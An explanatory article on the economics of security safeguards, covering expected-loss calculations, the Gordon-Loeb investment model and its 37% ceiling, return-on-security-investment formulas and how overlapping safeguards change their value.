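# When is a security safeguard worth its cost? Risk reduction, friction and upkeep in security engineering and in restrictions on AI systems

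## What does it mean for a safeguard to be worth its cost?

A security safeguard, which much of the security literature calls a control, is any measure that lowers the chance or the size of a security loss. Door locks, backups, spam filters and password rules are all safeguards. Every safeguard has a cost, partly in money and partly in the time of people who meant no harm, such as a customer who cannot get into her own account. Security economics studies this tradeoff, including who benefits and who bears the cost. Its basic rule is that a safeguard is worth having when the harm it prevents exceeds its total cost. The rule applies both to a smoke detector in a computer room and to the restrictions that companies now place on AI systems, such as filters that block dangerous requests.

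### The basic terms

When a woman types her password into a website from a device it does not recognise, the site texts a six-digit code to the phone number it has on record and lets her in once she types the code. A thief who has stolen her password probably does not have her phone.

The threat in this case is the thief's attempt to get in. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) wrote *t* for the probability that someone attempts a breach during the period, *v* for the vulnerability, which is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and λ for the money lost if it does. The expected loss is the product of the three, *v* × *t* × λ.

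Suppose an account has a 5% chance of being attacked in a year, an attack succeeds 20% of the time when only a password protects the account, and a hijacking costs the owner $300. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.20 × $300, or $3 a year. This is an average across owners, since one in a hundred loses $300 and the rest lose nothing. If the code cuts the attacker's success rate to 2%, the expected loss falls by $2.70 to 30 cents a year. The remaining 30 cents is the residual risk, which is the expected loss with the safeguard in place.

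The code reduces vulnerability, which Gordon and Loeb assumed a firm can change most easily. Other safeguards reduce the threat. For example, a firm that gives fewer employees access to a file has fewer potential thieves. A backup reduces the size of the loss.

*New research* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019) describes a year-long study of Google accounts in which sign-in codes sent by text blocked 100% of automated bots, 96% of bulk phishing (fake sign-in pages sent out in quantity) and 76% of attacks aimed at a particular person. These figures are old, and attackers were already adapting at the time. The study found phishing pages that tested a victim's password in real time and then asked for the code too. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the current rules from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies codes sent over the telephone network as "restricted"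 and does not count them as resistant to phishing. The benefit of blocking attacks also depends on how much harm they would do, so stopping 96% of attacks on accounts that nobody would miss saves almost nothing.

### Four kinds of cost

A safeguard is worth its cost if the expected loss it removes is greater than its purchase cost, plus the friction it causes, plus its maintenance burden, plus the expected loss that the safeguard itself adds. With every term in dollars per year:

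E₀ − E₁ > P + F + M + A

E₀ is the expected loss with the existing safeguards, and E₁ is the residual risk after the new one is added. P is the purchase cost spread over the safeguard's working life. F is friction, meaning the time, effort and lost work that the safeguard imposes on legitimate users. M is the maintenance burden, meaning the recurring work of configuring, updating, monitoring and repairing the safeguard. A is the expected loss from failures that would not exist without the safeguard. E₁ excludes these losses to avoid counting them twice.

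The security technologist Bruce Schneier posed much the same test as five questions in the April 2002 issue of his newsletter, Crypto-Gram. What problem does the measure solve? How well does it solve it? What new problems does it add? What are its economic and social costs? Is it worth those costs? He judged that stronger cockpit doors and passengers' new readiness to fight back were the only airline security measures introduced since September 11 that had any real value.

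Purchase cost is hard to forget because someone has to approve it, but people still miscalculate it. To compare a one-off price with a yearly loss, the buyer has to spread the price over the system's life, so a $30,000 system that lasts five years counts as $6,000 a year, ignoring interest. Buyers can also leave out the hours staff spend choosing and installing the system, which seldom appear on the invoice. The opposite mistake is to keep counting the price of something already bought. The National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979) told US agencies to count only the yearly upkeep of measures they had already installed, because no decision could recover the money spent on installation.

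The friction a safeguard causes doesn't show up as an expense. Users bear it, usually in amounts too small for any one of them to complain about. Fetching a phone might take only twenty seconds, but over a million sign-ins that adds up to more than 5,500 hours. A lockout is worse. Thomas and Moscicki described an experiment in which 38% of users did not have access to their phone when Google challenged them, and another 34% could not recall their secondary email address. They gave friction and the risk of lockout as the reasons Google demanded extra proof only at suspicious sign-ins, such as those from a new location or device.

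Maintenance begins after the decision to adopt a safeguard, and it often falls to operating staff who had no part in that decision. The National Bureau of Standards' *Guidelines for Automatic Data Processing Physical Security and Risk Management* (1974) describe how dust in a computer room sets off smoke detectors. Staff who tire of the false alarms turn down the sensitivity or silence the bell, and a real fire then burns longer before anyone responds. The Bureau therefore recommended that a qualified person test the system at installation and at least once a year afterwards. Login codes sent by phone also need upkeep, because people change numbers, lose handsets or live where there is no mobile signal. NIST requires services to have another method ready for these users.

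The last term, the loss that the safeguard adds, is probably the easiest to miss, because a buyer tends to think about the attack that the safeguard stops. Suppose a thief persuades a phone company to move a victim's number to a new SIM card. If the website requires both the password and a code sent to that number, the thief still needs the password, just as before the site used codes. Any loss from a thief who has both is part of the residual risk. But if the site also lets anyone who holds the number reset the password, the thief can get in without knowing the password, and the phone safeguard created that route. The victim bears the resulting loss, at least at first. NIST advises services to consider warning signs such as a SIM change or a transferred number before they send a code.

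Official guidance has long recognised this term. In 1979 the Bureau warned agencies not to let measures against one threat make another more frequent. NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management* considers both the risks of an online service that an identity system might address and the additional risks that the identity system introduces. The 1974 guidelines describe a fire in July 1973 at the US Military Personnel Records Center in Overland, Missouri. The building's design had overemphasised protection against other risks. It had no sprinklers, and firefighters could not easily reach the fire. The Bureau judged that the records suffered much more damage than sprinkler heads would have caused.

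Since the four costs fall on different people, a safeguard can be worth its cost to the organisation that buys it but not to everyone taken together. A company that counts its own spending but ignores its customers' time will tend to install too many safeguards. If its customers also bear the losses from break-ins, it may install too few.

### Why the comparison is marginal

E₀ is the expected loss given the safeguards already in place. The inequality gives the wrong answer if someone uses the loss with no protection at all instead. The 1974 guidelines show how large the error can be with a hypothetical example of two measures, J and K, and several threats. J on its own, used only where it pays, costs $10,000 a year and removes $34,000 of expected loss, a net gain of $24,000. K on its own costs $17,000 and removes $42,000, a net gain of $25,000. But $20,000 of each measure's benefit comes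 from the same effect on the same threat, and an agency can save that $20,000 only once. With K in place, J still costs $10,000 but removes only $14,000 more, so its net gain falls to $4,000.

J still passes, but only if, as the Bureau assumed, the two measures' effects on the other threats add up in full. If those effects overlapped too, J would remove nothing that K had not already removed, and the $10,000 would be wasted. When the Bureau reused the example in 1979, it was less enthusiastic about buying both and said that an agency in a less sensitive situation might prefer not to spend the money.

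NIST's current password rules require websites to reject passwords that appear on a list of common or stolen ones. NIST says very large lists add little, because sites must also limit the number of wrong guesses. An attacker with a limited number of guesses will never reach the ten-millionth most popular password.

American negligence law has a similar rule. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand held that a party who causes an injury is negligent if the burden of adequate precautions was less than the probability of the injury multiplied by its gravity. Soo Hoo's *How Much Is Enough?* (2002) applies this formula to computer security. It follows the legal scholar Richard Posner in holding that the comparison must be made in small steps, so spending on safety should stop at the point where another dollar saves a dollar or less.

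That stopping point normally leaves some risk. Gordon and Loeb's example of a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground is perfectly confidential but useless. In their model of how much a firm should spend on security in total, each extra dollar reduces vulnerability by less than the one before, and no finite sum brings it to zero. Google's use of phone codes also left some risk. Text codes let through about a quarter of the targeted attacks in the 2019 study, while no user who relied only on security keys (small physical devices that prove who is signing in) fell victim to targeted phishing. Google still recommended its strongest protection programme to high-risk users, such as journalists and political campaign teams, and did not require it for everyone. It estimated that about one user in a million faced the kind of attackers who hijack accounts for a fee.

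By the same reasoning, a safeguard can be right for one organisation and wrong for another. If the code for the illustrative account above costs $2 per account per year, all four terms included, it is worth having because it removes $2.70 of expected loss. On a hobby forum where a hijacked account does $30 of damage, the same code against the same attackers removes only 27 cents, far less than it costs. At a stockbroker where the damage is $3,000, it removes $27 and would be worth having even if it were several times more annoying. Threats also vary between organisations. The 1979 guideline noted that a tornado is a real possibility on the interior plains of the United States and a very remote one in most coastal regions, so two agencies with identical computers could reasonably make different choices about storm protection.

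### Origins of the method

The calculation is older than the academic field. In its 1974 guidelines, which the consultant Robert Jacobson largely wrote under contract, the Bureau asked federal computer centres to estimate an "annual loss expectancy" for each threat. The worked example for power failures used four outage lengths. An hour's outage cost $3,000 and had a yearly probability of 0.75, four hours cost $21,000 at 0.31, eight hours cost $67,000 at 0.10, and a full day cost $260,000 at 0.09. Multiplying each cost by its probability and adding the results gives an expected loss of $38,860 a year. The day-long outage was the least likely of the four but accounts for 60% of that total. The Bureau required the annual cost of the chosen measures to be less than the reduction in expected annual loss, and the mix to be the one with the lowest total cost.

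Power failures suit this treatment because utilities keep records of them. Deliberate wrongdoing is harder to treat this way, as the Bureau admitted. It first estimated losses from fraud by tampering with three payment programs at $155,000 a year, then reexamined its assumptions and found that the figure might be $20,000. A safeguard costing $50,000 a year could have been well worth its cost under the first estimate but not under the second. The Bureau still argued that disciplined thinking about risk was worth the effort even where the numbers were rough.

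Reed's *Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1977), an interim document, led to the 1979 guideline, which adapted a procedure by Robert Courtney of IBM. Courtney's procedure was deliberately rough. Analysts rounded the impact of each event to a power of ten, from $10 to $100 million, and its frequency to a similar scale, from once in 300 years to 100 times a day, then looked up the yearly loss in a table. They expressed every loss in dollars, including ruined careers and the suffering of a pensioner whose cheque came late, on the ground that courts already compensate mental anguish with money.

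The yearly loss figure never became a formal standard, but Soo Hoo found that many later risk models treated it as one. Its main defect, which he also identified, is that a single number cannot distinguish a small loss that happens every week from a huge one that happens once in a century, even though only the second may threaten an organisation's survival. His earlier working paper, *How Much Is Enough?* (2000), traced the first generation's trouble to a binary view of security, which trapped risk modellers in endless assessment and disagreement. In February 2005, NIST, the successor to the National Bureau of Standards, withdrew the Bureau's 1974 guidelines, which newer guidance had replaced.

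Security economics as a field dates from about 2001. The 1970s method had added up the losses of an agency and its users as though one party paid them all. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson observed that different parties often bear these losses. When customers disputed a withdrawal from a cash machine, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, but in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible. American banks spent less on security yet suffered much less fraud. Anderson argued that banks which did not bear the losses became careless and spent their security budgets badly. He also cited the economist Hal Varian's example of a computer owner who might happily pay $100 for software that protects her own machine but would hardly pay $1 to stop criminals from using that machine to attack Amazon.

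In *Security Economics*, Anderson (2012) traces the ideas to conversations with Varian that began in May 2000, and recalls that about 17 people heard him present the paper at a conference in December 2001. He and Varian organised the first Workshop on the Economics of Information Security at Berkeley the following June, and attendance doubled in its second year. The workshop still meets, and the subjects in its *Call for Papers* for June 2026 included software patching, cyber-insurance, the costs of cybercrime and the quantification of cyber-risk, the task that the Bureau set federal computer centres in 1974.

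## How much should an organisation spend on security in total?

Under the 1974 guidelines, federal agencies were to pick the cheapest mix from a list of possible measures. A firm setting a budget often has no such list yet. It needs to know how quickly its expected loss falls as spending rises, and where to stop. Gordon and Loeb's 2002 model is the standard treatment of that problem. It is mostly known for the result that a firm should spend at most about 37% of an expected loss on reducing it.

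### The model

Gordon and Loeb considered a firm with one set of information to protect, such as a customer list, over a single period. They assumed the firm can change its vulnerability *v* but not the threat probability *t*, so they combined *t* and the cost of a breach, λ, into one figure, L = tλ. The expected loss before any new spending is then vL. They also assumed the firm is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average outcome, and they left out catastrophic losses and losses to outsiders.

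The firm chooses how many dollars, *z*, to spend on further security. The breach function, S(z, v), is the probability that an attempt still succeeds after the firm has spent *z* on information whose vulnerability was *v*. Gordon and Loeb made three assumptions about this function. Information that nobody could breach to begin with stays that way, so S(z, 0) = 0. If the firm spends nothing, the vulnerability stays the same, so S(0, v) = v. Finally, each extra dollar lowers the probability of a breach by less than the one before and never brings it to zero.

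The net benefit of spending *z* is the expected loss it removes, minus *z* itself:

[v − S(z, v)]L − z

To find the best *z*, suppose the firm has already spent some money and is considering one more dollar. That dollar lowers the probability of a breach by a small amount and saves L times that amount. If the saving is more than a dollar, the firm should go ahead. Because each dollar saves less than the one before, the saving passes through one dollar only once, and the firm should stop there. With S′ for the slope of S as *z* increases, the condition is

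−S′(z, v) × L = 1

If even the first dollar spent on security saves less than a dollar, the best amount to spend is zero. This is the stopping rule that Soo Hoo took from negligence law, applied to a whole budget.

*z* is the increase over what a firm already spends on security, so the total is its existing spending plus *z*. *z* should also include friction and maintenance.

The condition gives a number only when someone supplies a formula for S. Gordon and Loeb worked with two families of formulas:

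Class I: S(z, v) = v / (αz + 1)^β, with α > 0 and β ≥ 1

Class II: S(z, v) = v^(αz + 1), with α > 0

Here α and β measure how much protection a dollar buys. For example, in class I with β = 1 and α = 0.000008, a firm with an initial expected loss vL of $500,000 reduces it to $500,000 / (0.000008z + 1) by spending *z*. The next dollar saves 4 / (0.000008z + 1)² dollars, where the 4 is 500,000 × 0.000008. The saving equals one dollar when 0.000008z + 1 = 2, so the best amount to spend is $125,000. That halves the expected loss to $250,000 and leaves the firm $125,000 better off.

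| Extra spending | Expected loss left | Net benefit | Saving from the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $500,000 | $0 | $4.00 |
| $50,000 | $357,143 | $92,857 | $2.04 |
| $125,000 | $250,000 | $125,000 | $1.00 |
| $250,000 | $166,667 | $83,333 | $0.44 |
| $375,000 | $125,000 | $0 | $0.25 |

A budget of $375,000 still breaks even, although it is three times as large as it should be. Checking that a security budget saves at least what it costs is therefore a weak test.

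### The 37% ceiling

In the worked case the best spend is 25% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb showed that no value of α gives a higher share when β = 1. For larger β the highest possible share is (β/(β + 1))^(β + 1). This is 30% for β = 2 and 35% for β = 10, and as β grows it approaches 1/e, or about 36.8%, where e is the base of natural logarithms. The upper limit for Class II is also 1/e.

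Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, gave a short proof that covers many more functions and makes it clearer where the number comes from. It requires S to be log-convex in *z*, meaning that each dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Let R be the expected loss that remains at the best spend *z*. The last dollar spent removes one dollar of expected loss, a fraction 1/R of what remains, and every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction. Taking back all *z* dollars would therefore multiply the loss by at least e^(z/R), so the original expected loss vL is at least R × e^(z/R). As a share of vL, *z* is then at most (z/R) × e^(−z/R), which is never larger than 1/e, the value it takes when z = R.

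A firm therefore reaches the ceiling only if every dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk and the best amount to spend equals the expected loss that remains. If its expected loss were $500,000 before this spending, the firm would spend about $184,000 and still face about $184,000 of expected loss.

Most cases fall well below 37%, which makes it a bad target. Suppose α in the worked case were 0.000002, a quarter of its original value. Even the first dollar would only just pay for itself, so the firm should spend nothing. If α were 0.0002, spending $45,000 would remove 90% of the loss, and little of the rest would be worth paying to remove. A firm that budgeted 37% would spend $184,000 in both cases. With the weak safeguards, it would end up about $49,000 worse off than if it had spent nothing. With the strong ones, it would spend about four times as much as it should.

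The percentage applies to the expected loss, which Gordon and Loeb said is typically an order of magnitude smaller than the potential losses that security vendors stress. A $5 million breach with a one-in-ten chance of happening has an expected loss of $500,000, so the ceiling is $184,000. Taking 37% of the full $5 million would wrongly give $1.8 million.

### Vulnerable assets that deserve less money

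Gordon and Loeb's second result, which comes from class II, is that spending the most on whatever is easiest to break into can be a mistake. Under the class II formula, every dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk, but that percentage depends on *v* and shrinks towards zero as *v* approaches 1.

A hypothetical firm has two databases, both with L = $400,000 and α = 0.00001, values that Gordon and Loeb used. The customer database has a vulnerability of 0.4 and the sales database 0.9. Under class II, the first dollar spent on the customer database reduces the expected loss by $1.47, and the best spend is about $42,000. The first dollar spent on the sales database reduces the expected loss by only 38 cents, so the best spend is zero, even though that database's expected loss is $360,000 and the customer database's is $160,000. With these values, spending pays only for vulnerabilities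 between roughly 0.1 and 0.7. Under class I with β = 1, the sales database gets more than the customer database, and the best spends are about $90,000 and $26,000.

Gordon and Loeb's example of a hopeless case was the news that a firm is trying to sell a business unit. So many people could leak it that monitoring employees and business contacts would cost a lot and achieve little. Lelarge found that such cases cannot arise if a dollar always lowers the probability of a breach by more when the vulnerability is higher, because the best amount to spend then never falls as vulnerability rises. Class I meets this condition, unlike class II.

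The second result therefore depends on whether anything real behaves like class II, and the evidence is thin. Willemson's 2010 paper, *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, pointed out that when *v* is 1 the class II formula equals 1 whatever the firm spends, so no amount of spending could reduce the risk to a fully exposed system. He doubted that any real threat works like that. The only supporting evidence he could cite was Tanaka and Matsuura's study of email viruses in Japan, which compared class II only with class I, and he noted that other formulas might fit better. He also found that the original assumptions allow functions under which the more vulnerable of two assets ends up safer after the same spending, and he proposed a fourth assumption to exclude such functions.

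A very vulnerable asset can also warrant less spending than a less vulnerable one, because it is easier to fix. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, 2016) describes a fictional appliance maker that buys security in units of $1 million. One of its databases is worth $100 million and has an 80% chance of a breach. The paper assumes that the first $1 million would cut the expected loss from $80 million to $10 million, and on its figures the company should stop after spending $3 million. An equally valuable database with a 60% chance of a breach gets $4 million, because its risk falls more slowly. That $4 million is still under 7% of the database's $60 million expected loss.

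### Where the ceiling fails

The ceiling does not hold for every function that meets Gordon and Loeb's three assumptions, a question they had left open. In 2006 Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, built a counterexample from the formula v(1 − z/b)^k, where *b* is the price of removing the threat completely. If *b* and the expected loss are both $500,000 and *k* is just above 2, the best spend is close to $250,000, or half the expected loss. He then changed the far end of the curve so that the risk never reached zero, which satisfied the original assumptions without changing the best spend. Without the requirement that the second derivative of S be continuous, *k* can fall towards 1 and the best spend can approach the whole expected loss.

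The counterexample works because each dollar removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk than the one before. Halfway to *b*, a dollar removes twice the percentage that the first dollar did. Lelarge's proof excludes this, and he argued that the exclusion is reasonable. Suppose a firm can choose among many independent safeguards, each of which lets through a fixed proportion of attacks. If the firm buys the best-value safeguards first, and can buy part of a safeguard, each dollar removes a smaller percentage than the one before. Another mathematician, Baryshnikov, also extended the ceiling to a wide range of functions in 2012.

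Independence is a strong assumption. An alarm and a guard who answers it each do little without the other. If an attacker can enter a network through any unpatched computer, patching the first half of the machines may hardly help, while patching the last few may help a lot. Hausken studied functions of this sort, in which the return on further spending rises, stays constant, or rises and then falls. Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021) review that work in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* and explain that the best spend can then exceed 37% and can jump when vulnerability changes slightly. These functions break Gordon and Loeb's third assumption, so they limit where the model applies but don't contradict it.

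Safeguards also come in lumps. A firm can't buy a third of a backup site, for example. Gordon and Loeb acknowledged this but defended smooth curves as a first approximation, because firms can often break spending into small pieces. They also said that the ceiling depends critically on there being no new fixed costs. Suppose the firm in the worked case had to pay $100,000 before any safeguard had an effect. The best total would rise to $225,000, or 45% of the expected loss, and the firm would still come out $25,000 ahead. If the fixed cost were more than $125,000, the firm should spend nothing.

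The ceiling is often quoted without these conditions. For example, *SECAdvisor* (2023) describes a planning tool that uses the model and presents 37% as a limit that always holds. If a proposal exceeds 37%, that is a good reason to ask whether the money buys something indivisible or eliminates a threat, but it isn't enough to reject the proposal.

### Protection that lasts and attackers who adapt

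Much of the security that firms buy lasts beyond the single period the original model covers, so the model leaves out some of its benefit. Krutilla and colleagues modelled protection as an asset that loses a fraction δ of its value each year and ties up money that could have earned a return *r* elsewhere. The yearly cost of holding the asset is (*r* + δ) times its value, and the original model is the special case in which *r* + δ = 1.

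They took returns of 3% to 20% and depreciation of 10% to 33% as plausible, though they noted that little is known about how fast security assets wear out. These ranges put the sum of the two rates, *r* + δ, between 0.13 and 0.53. For class I functions, a firm should hold protective assets worth at most 0.37/(*r* + δ) times its expected yearly loss. A firm with an expected loss of $500,000 a year could justify a system worth up to about $350,000 if it wears out quickly and the cost of capital is high, or about $1.4 million if it lasts and the cost of capital is low. The ceiling on the yearly cost is still 37% of the expected yearly loss. Comparing the purchase price of a long-lived system with a single year's loss therefore makes the system look far too expensive.

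Longer-lasting protection also justifies removing more of the risk. In one example, the best level of spending removes 37% of the expected loss under the original model, and between 59% and 84% under the version with lasting assets. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) extends the model to several periods and finds that a technological shift could lower the best level of spending, so a longer horizon does not always favour spending more.

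Gordon and Loeb also held the threat fixed, and acknowledged that real attackers change strategy when a firm improves its defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker who decides how much to invest in breaking in. The defender's optimal spending can then jump between nothing and an all-out effort as the initial vulnerability changes, and can be as high as the full potential loss L. The original model's optimum is too low over broad ranges of vulnerability. This objection seems more serious than the mathematical counterexamples, at least for firms that face professional criminals, because such attackers compare targets. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) relaxes a related assumption by letting attacks come in clusters instead of at a constant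 rate.

### Estimating the inputs

Every version of the model requires an estimate of how much risk a dollar removes, and researchers have measured this far less than they have theorised about it. Gordon and Loeb admitted that there is no simple procedure for finding the probability of a threat or of its success. In their 2016 paper with Zhou, they said there is no simple procedure for finding the productivity of spending either. The exponents in the appliance maker's budget were assumptions. Willemson saw no reason to think that either of the original classes describes any real safeguard.

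Breach records can help to estimate vL. Carfora and Orlando (2024), in *Application of the Gordon Loeb model to security investment metrics*, used a public list of American data breaches from 2010 to 2019 to estimate a typical business's yearly loss. They took the chance of at least one breach in a year to be about 9%. The list omits breaches that never became public, and it gives losses in stolen records instead of dollars, so they had to convert records into money with formulas from earlier research. Even a perfect list would not be enough to estimate α and β, which would also require knowing what each firm had spent and how many breaches a different budget would have prevented.

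Getting the budget somewhat wrong does little harm when the safeguards work well, but paying for safeguards that barely work is a more expensive mistake. Suppose the firm in the worked case spends $125,000 because it believes that α is 0.000008. If the true value is four times higher, the firm should have spent $93,750, but overspending leaves it only about $6,000 worse off. If the true value is four times lower, the $125,000 removes only $100,000 of expected loss, so the firm loses $25,000.

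Gordon, Loeb and Zhou returned to the subject in 2026 with "Cybersecurity Budgeting: A Cyber Risk Perspective". Maryland Smith Research's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026) lists eight obstacles that the paper addresses, including the invisibility of savings from attacks that never happened, extreme uncertainty about the probability of a breach and the continuing difficulty of measuring what security spending achieves. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou kept 37% as a general upper limit. To deal with fast-changing threats, including attacks that use AI, they recommended keeping the static model and updating its inputs as new information arrives.

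The best spend is easy to update when only the number of attacks changes. If the threat probability in the worked case doubled, the expected loss would rise to $1 million and the best spend from $125,000 to about $229,000. But better attack tools might also reduce α, making each dollar of defence less effective. If α halved as the threat probability doubled, the best spend would be $250,000. If α fell to an eighth instead, the best spend would be zero, and the firm would do better to look for different safeguards than to buy more of the same.

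## How do you test whether one safeguard pays?

A firm that has set a security budget still has to choose which safeguards to buy. Analysts usually test a single safeguard with two standard formulas. The arithmetic is easy, and most mistakes come from leaving out costs or trusting estimates too much.

### Loss expectancy and return

Annualised loss expectancy (ALE) is the expected loss for one year, the same quantity that the 1974 guidelines asked federal computer centres to estimate. It multiplies the cost of one incident, the single loss expectancy (SLE), by the expected number of incidents a year, the annual rate of occurrence (ARO):

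ALE = SLE × ARO

Return on security investment (ROSI) is the loss a safeguard removes, minus its cost, as a share of that cost. With *m* for the fraction of the ALE that the safeguard removes and *C* for its yearly cost,

ROSI = (ALE × m − C) / C

ENISA's *Introduction to Return on Security Investment* (2012), a guide from the EU's network security agency, applies the formulas to a company that suffers five virus attacks a year at €15,000 each, an ALE of €75,000. Antivirus software that blocks 80% of them saves €60,000 a year. The software costs €25,000 a year, including €10,000 for training, installation and maintenance, so the return is 140%.

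An illustrative firm has 200 staff and a 5% chance each year of a break-in that would cost $2 million, so its annualized loss expectancy (ALE) is $100,000. For a $10,000 licence, a vendor offers an extra sign-in check that would remove 40% of this loss, or $40,000 a year. The net saving of $30,000 is a 300% return on the licence.

The check also takes each employee one minute a day. That comes to 733 hours across all employees over 220 working days, or $44,000 at $60 an hour. Upkeep costs another $5,000. These bring the total cost to $59,000 a year, and the return falls to about −32%.

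| Version of the sign-in check | Yearly cost | Loss removed | Net benefit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence only | $10,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 | 300% |
| With upkeep and one minute a day | $59,000 | $40,000 | −$19,000 | −32% |
| With upkeep and 15 seconds a day | $26,000 | $40,000 | $14,000 | 54% |

The last row shows what would happen if the vendor made the check faster. The protection is the same, but the safeguard now pays.

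A percentage return is a poor way to choose between safeguards of different sizes. A $1,000 measure that removes $5,000 of loss returns 400% but leaves the firm only $4,000 better off, while the faster sign-in check leaves it $14,000 better off. If the firm can have only one, it should choose the sign-in check.

ROSI also doesn't account for when costs and savings occur. Stogner and Voicu (2026), in *Measuring Return on Risk Reduction*, described a consulting firm that pays $700,000 for an email filter at the start and $100,000 in each of the next three years. The filter reduces expected losses by $400,000 a year, so the firm spends $1 million to save $1.2 million, a return of 20%. But if the firm requires its money to earn 15% a year, the three yearly net savings of $300,000 are worth about $685,000 at the start, which is about $15,000 less than the initial payment. Stogner and Voicu would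 still use the simple formula for small or quick projects, such as those that pay for themselves within one or two years.

### Required effectiveness

Of the numbers in the formula, *m* is usually the hardest to find. Strada and Cimato (2025), in *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence*, looked at services that supply firms with information about attackers, and found no independent study with a general estimate of how much expected loss such services remove. They therefore began with how much the service would have to remove to break even. This required effectiveness is the yearly cost divided by the ALE:

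m* = C / ALE

For the one-minute sign-in check it is $59,000 / $100,000, or 59%. Someone who counted only the licence would have put it at 10%.

The threshold is often easier to judge than the true figure, because the buyer only has to decide whether the check would remove at least 59% of the expected loss. An engineer who can't say whether it would remove 25% or 45% can still say that it would not remove 59%. The threshold can also turn out to be unrealistic. If stolen passwords account for 60% of the firm's expected loss and the check does nothing about the rest, it would have to stop 98% of password attacks to break even.

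Government analysts use the same approach when they can't put a value on a benefit. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) quotes the US budget office's advice to ask how small the unquantified benefits could be before a rule yielded no net benefit. In a made-up example in the IADC Lexicon's *Break-even Analysis*, a security policy would have to cut the probability of attack by 99% to break even. The analysts think that unlikely and reject the policy.

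The required effectiveness still depends on the ALE, which may be just as uncertain. If the yearly chance of the $2 million loss were 10% instead of 5%, the sign-in check would need to remove only 29.5% of the expected loss. If it were 2%, the check would need to remove 147.5%, so it could not pay for itself even if it worked perfectly. Strada and Cimato treated both the chance of an incident and the effectiveness as unknown and calculated which combinations break even. In their illustrative bank, the service costs $400,000 a year and an incident costs $5.82 million. If the service removes 20% of the expected loss, it pays for itself only if the chance of an incident is above 34.4% a year. They warned against counting only the price of the service, because the information it provides prevents nothing until someone pays to act on it.

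### Overlap between safeguards

Suppose the firm installs the 15-second sign-in check, which reduces its expected loss from $100,000 to $60,000. It then considers a phishing filter that, on its own, would also have removed $40,000 of the original loss. If the filter stops 40% of the loss that gets past the check, it removes only $24,000. Together, the two safeguards remove 64% of the original loss rather than 80%.

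This can reverse the decision. A filter that costs $30,000 a year would leave the firm $10,000 better off on its own, but $6,000 worse off when added to the check. To break even, it would have to prevent 50% of the remaining loss, rather than 30% of the original loss.

The $24,000 assumes that the filter works as well on attacks that get past the check as on attacks in general. The filter adds nothing if it stops exactly the same attacks as the check, and the full $40,000 if it stops only attacks that the check misses. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper from the company Bud Ecosystem, similarly argues that multiplying the error rates of two checkers of security findings is not justified if the checkers can fail in the same ways.

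Because safeguards overlap, the order in which a firm buys them also affects how much each one appears to save. If the firm had bought the filter first, the filter would have appeared to save $40,000 and the sign-in check $24,000. To avoid this, the National Bureau of Standards told agencies in 1979 to compare costs and savings for each measure alone, for the whole combination, and for what each measure adds to the others. The last comparison also applies to a safeguard that a firm already owns. Dropping the filter would expose the firm to another $24,000 of expected loss, which is the figure to compare with the yearly cost of keeping it.

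### Testing a whole set of safeguards

With more than two safeguards, it is easier to calculate the expected loss for each possible set. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* gives a formula for this:

L(K) = Σ πⱼ ℓⱼ rⱼ(K) + L_intervention(K)

K is the set of safeguards, and *j* numbers the ways a loss could happen. For each way, πⱼ is its probability, ℓⱼ is the resulting loss, and rⱼ(K) is the probability that the harm still occurs with the safeguards in place. The final term is the expected loss that the safeguards themselves cause, for example when a faulty update to security software shuts down the computers it protects.

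In the illustrative firm, suppose stolen passwords account for 3 percentage points of the 5% yearly chance and unpatched servers for the other 2. The expected losses are then $60,000 and $40,000. The sign-in check stops two-thirds of password attacks. The phishing filter also stops two-thirds, and it stops the same share of those that get past the check. A patching service stops all the server attacks. Each of the three would remove $40,000 of expected loss on its own. Assume too that each has a 0.1% chance a year of causing a $2 million outage, which adds $2,000 of expected loss.

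| Safeguards | Password attacks | Server attacks | Outages they cause | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 | $40,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Sign-in check | $20,000 | $40,000 | $2,000 | $62,000 |
| Sign-in check and phishing filter | $6,667 | $40,000 | $4,000 | $50,667 |
| Sign-in check and patching service | $20,000 | $0 | $4,000 | $24,000 |

Once the sign-in check is in place, adding the filter reduces the total by about $11,000, and adding the patching service reduces it by $38,000. The filter adds much less than $24,000 because it works only on password attacks, most of which the check already stops. If the filter and the patching service each cost $15,000 a year, the firm should buy the patching service but not the filter, even though a vendor could truthfully advertise either as removing 40% of the risk.

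The formula requires the ways of losing money to be mutually exclusive. A firm might list phishing, ransomware and loss of customer data as separate risks, each with a 5% chance of costing $2 million, and add them up to $300,000 a year. If all three describe one attack, in which a criminal phishes an employee, copies the customer data and then locks the files, the expected loss is $100,000 a year, and the firm's total would make every safeguard look three times as valuable as it is.

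Counting blocked attacks is also a poor way to estimate rⱼ(K), because other safeguards might have stopped the same attacks. A filter may block 1,000 malicious emails a year, 990 of which other software would have caught. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* defines a safeguard's benefit as the difference between the expected loss with and without it, for the same population over the same period, and calls for measuring it with randomised trials or another sound causal method. Stogner and Voicu suggested introducing a safeguard in stages, so that the firm can compare departments that have it with those that don't.

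### Ranges instead of single numbers

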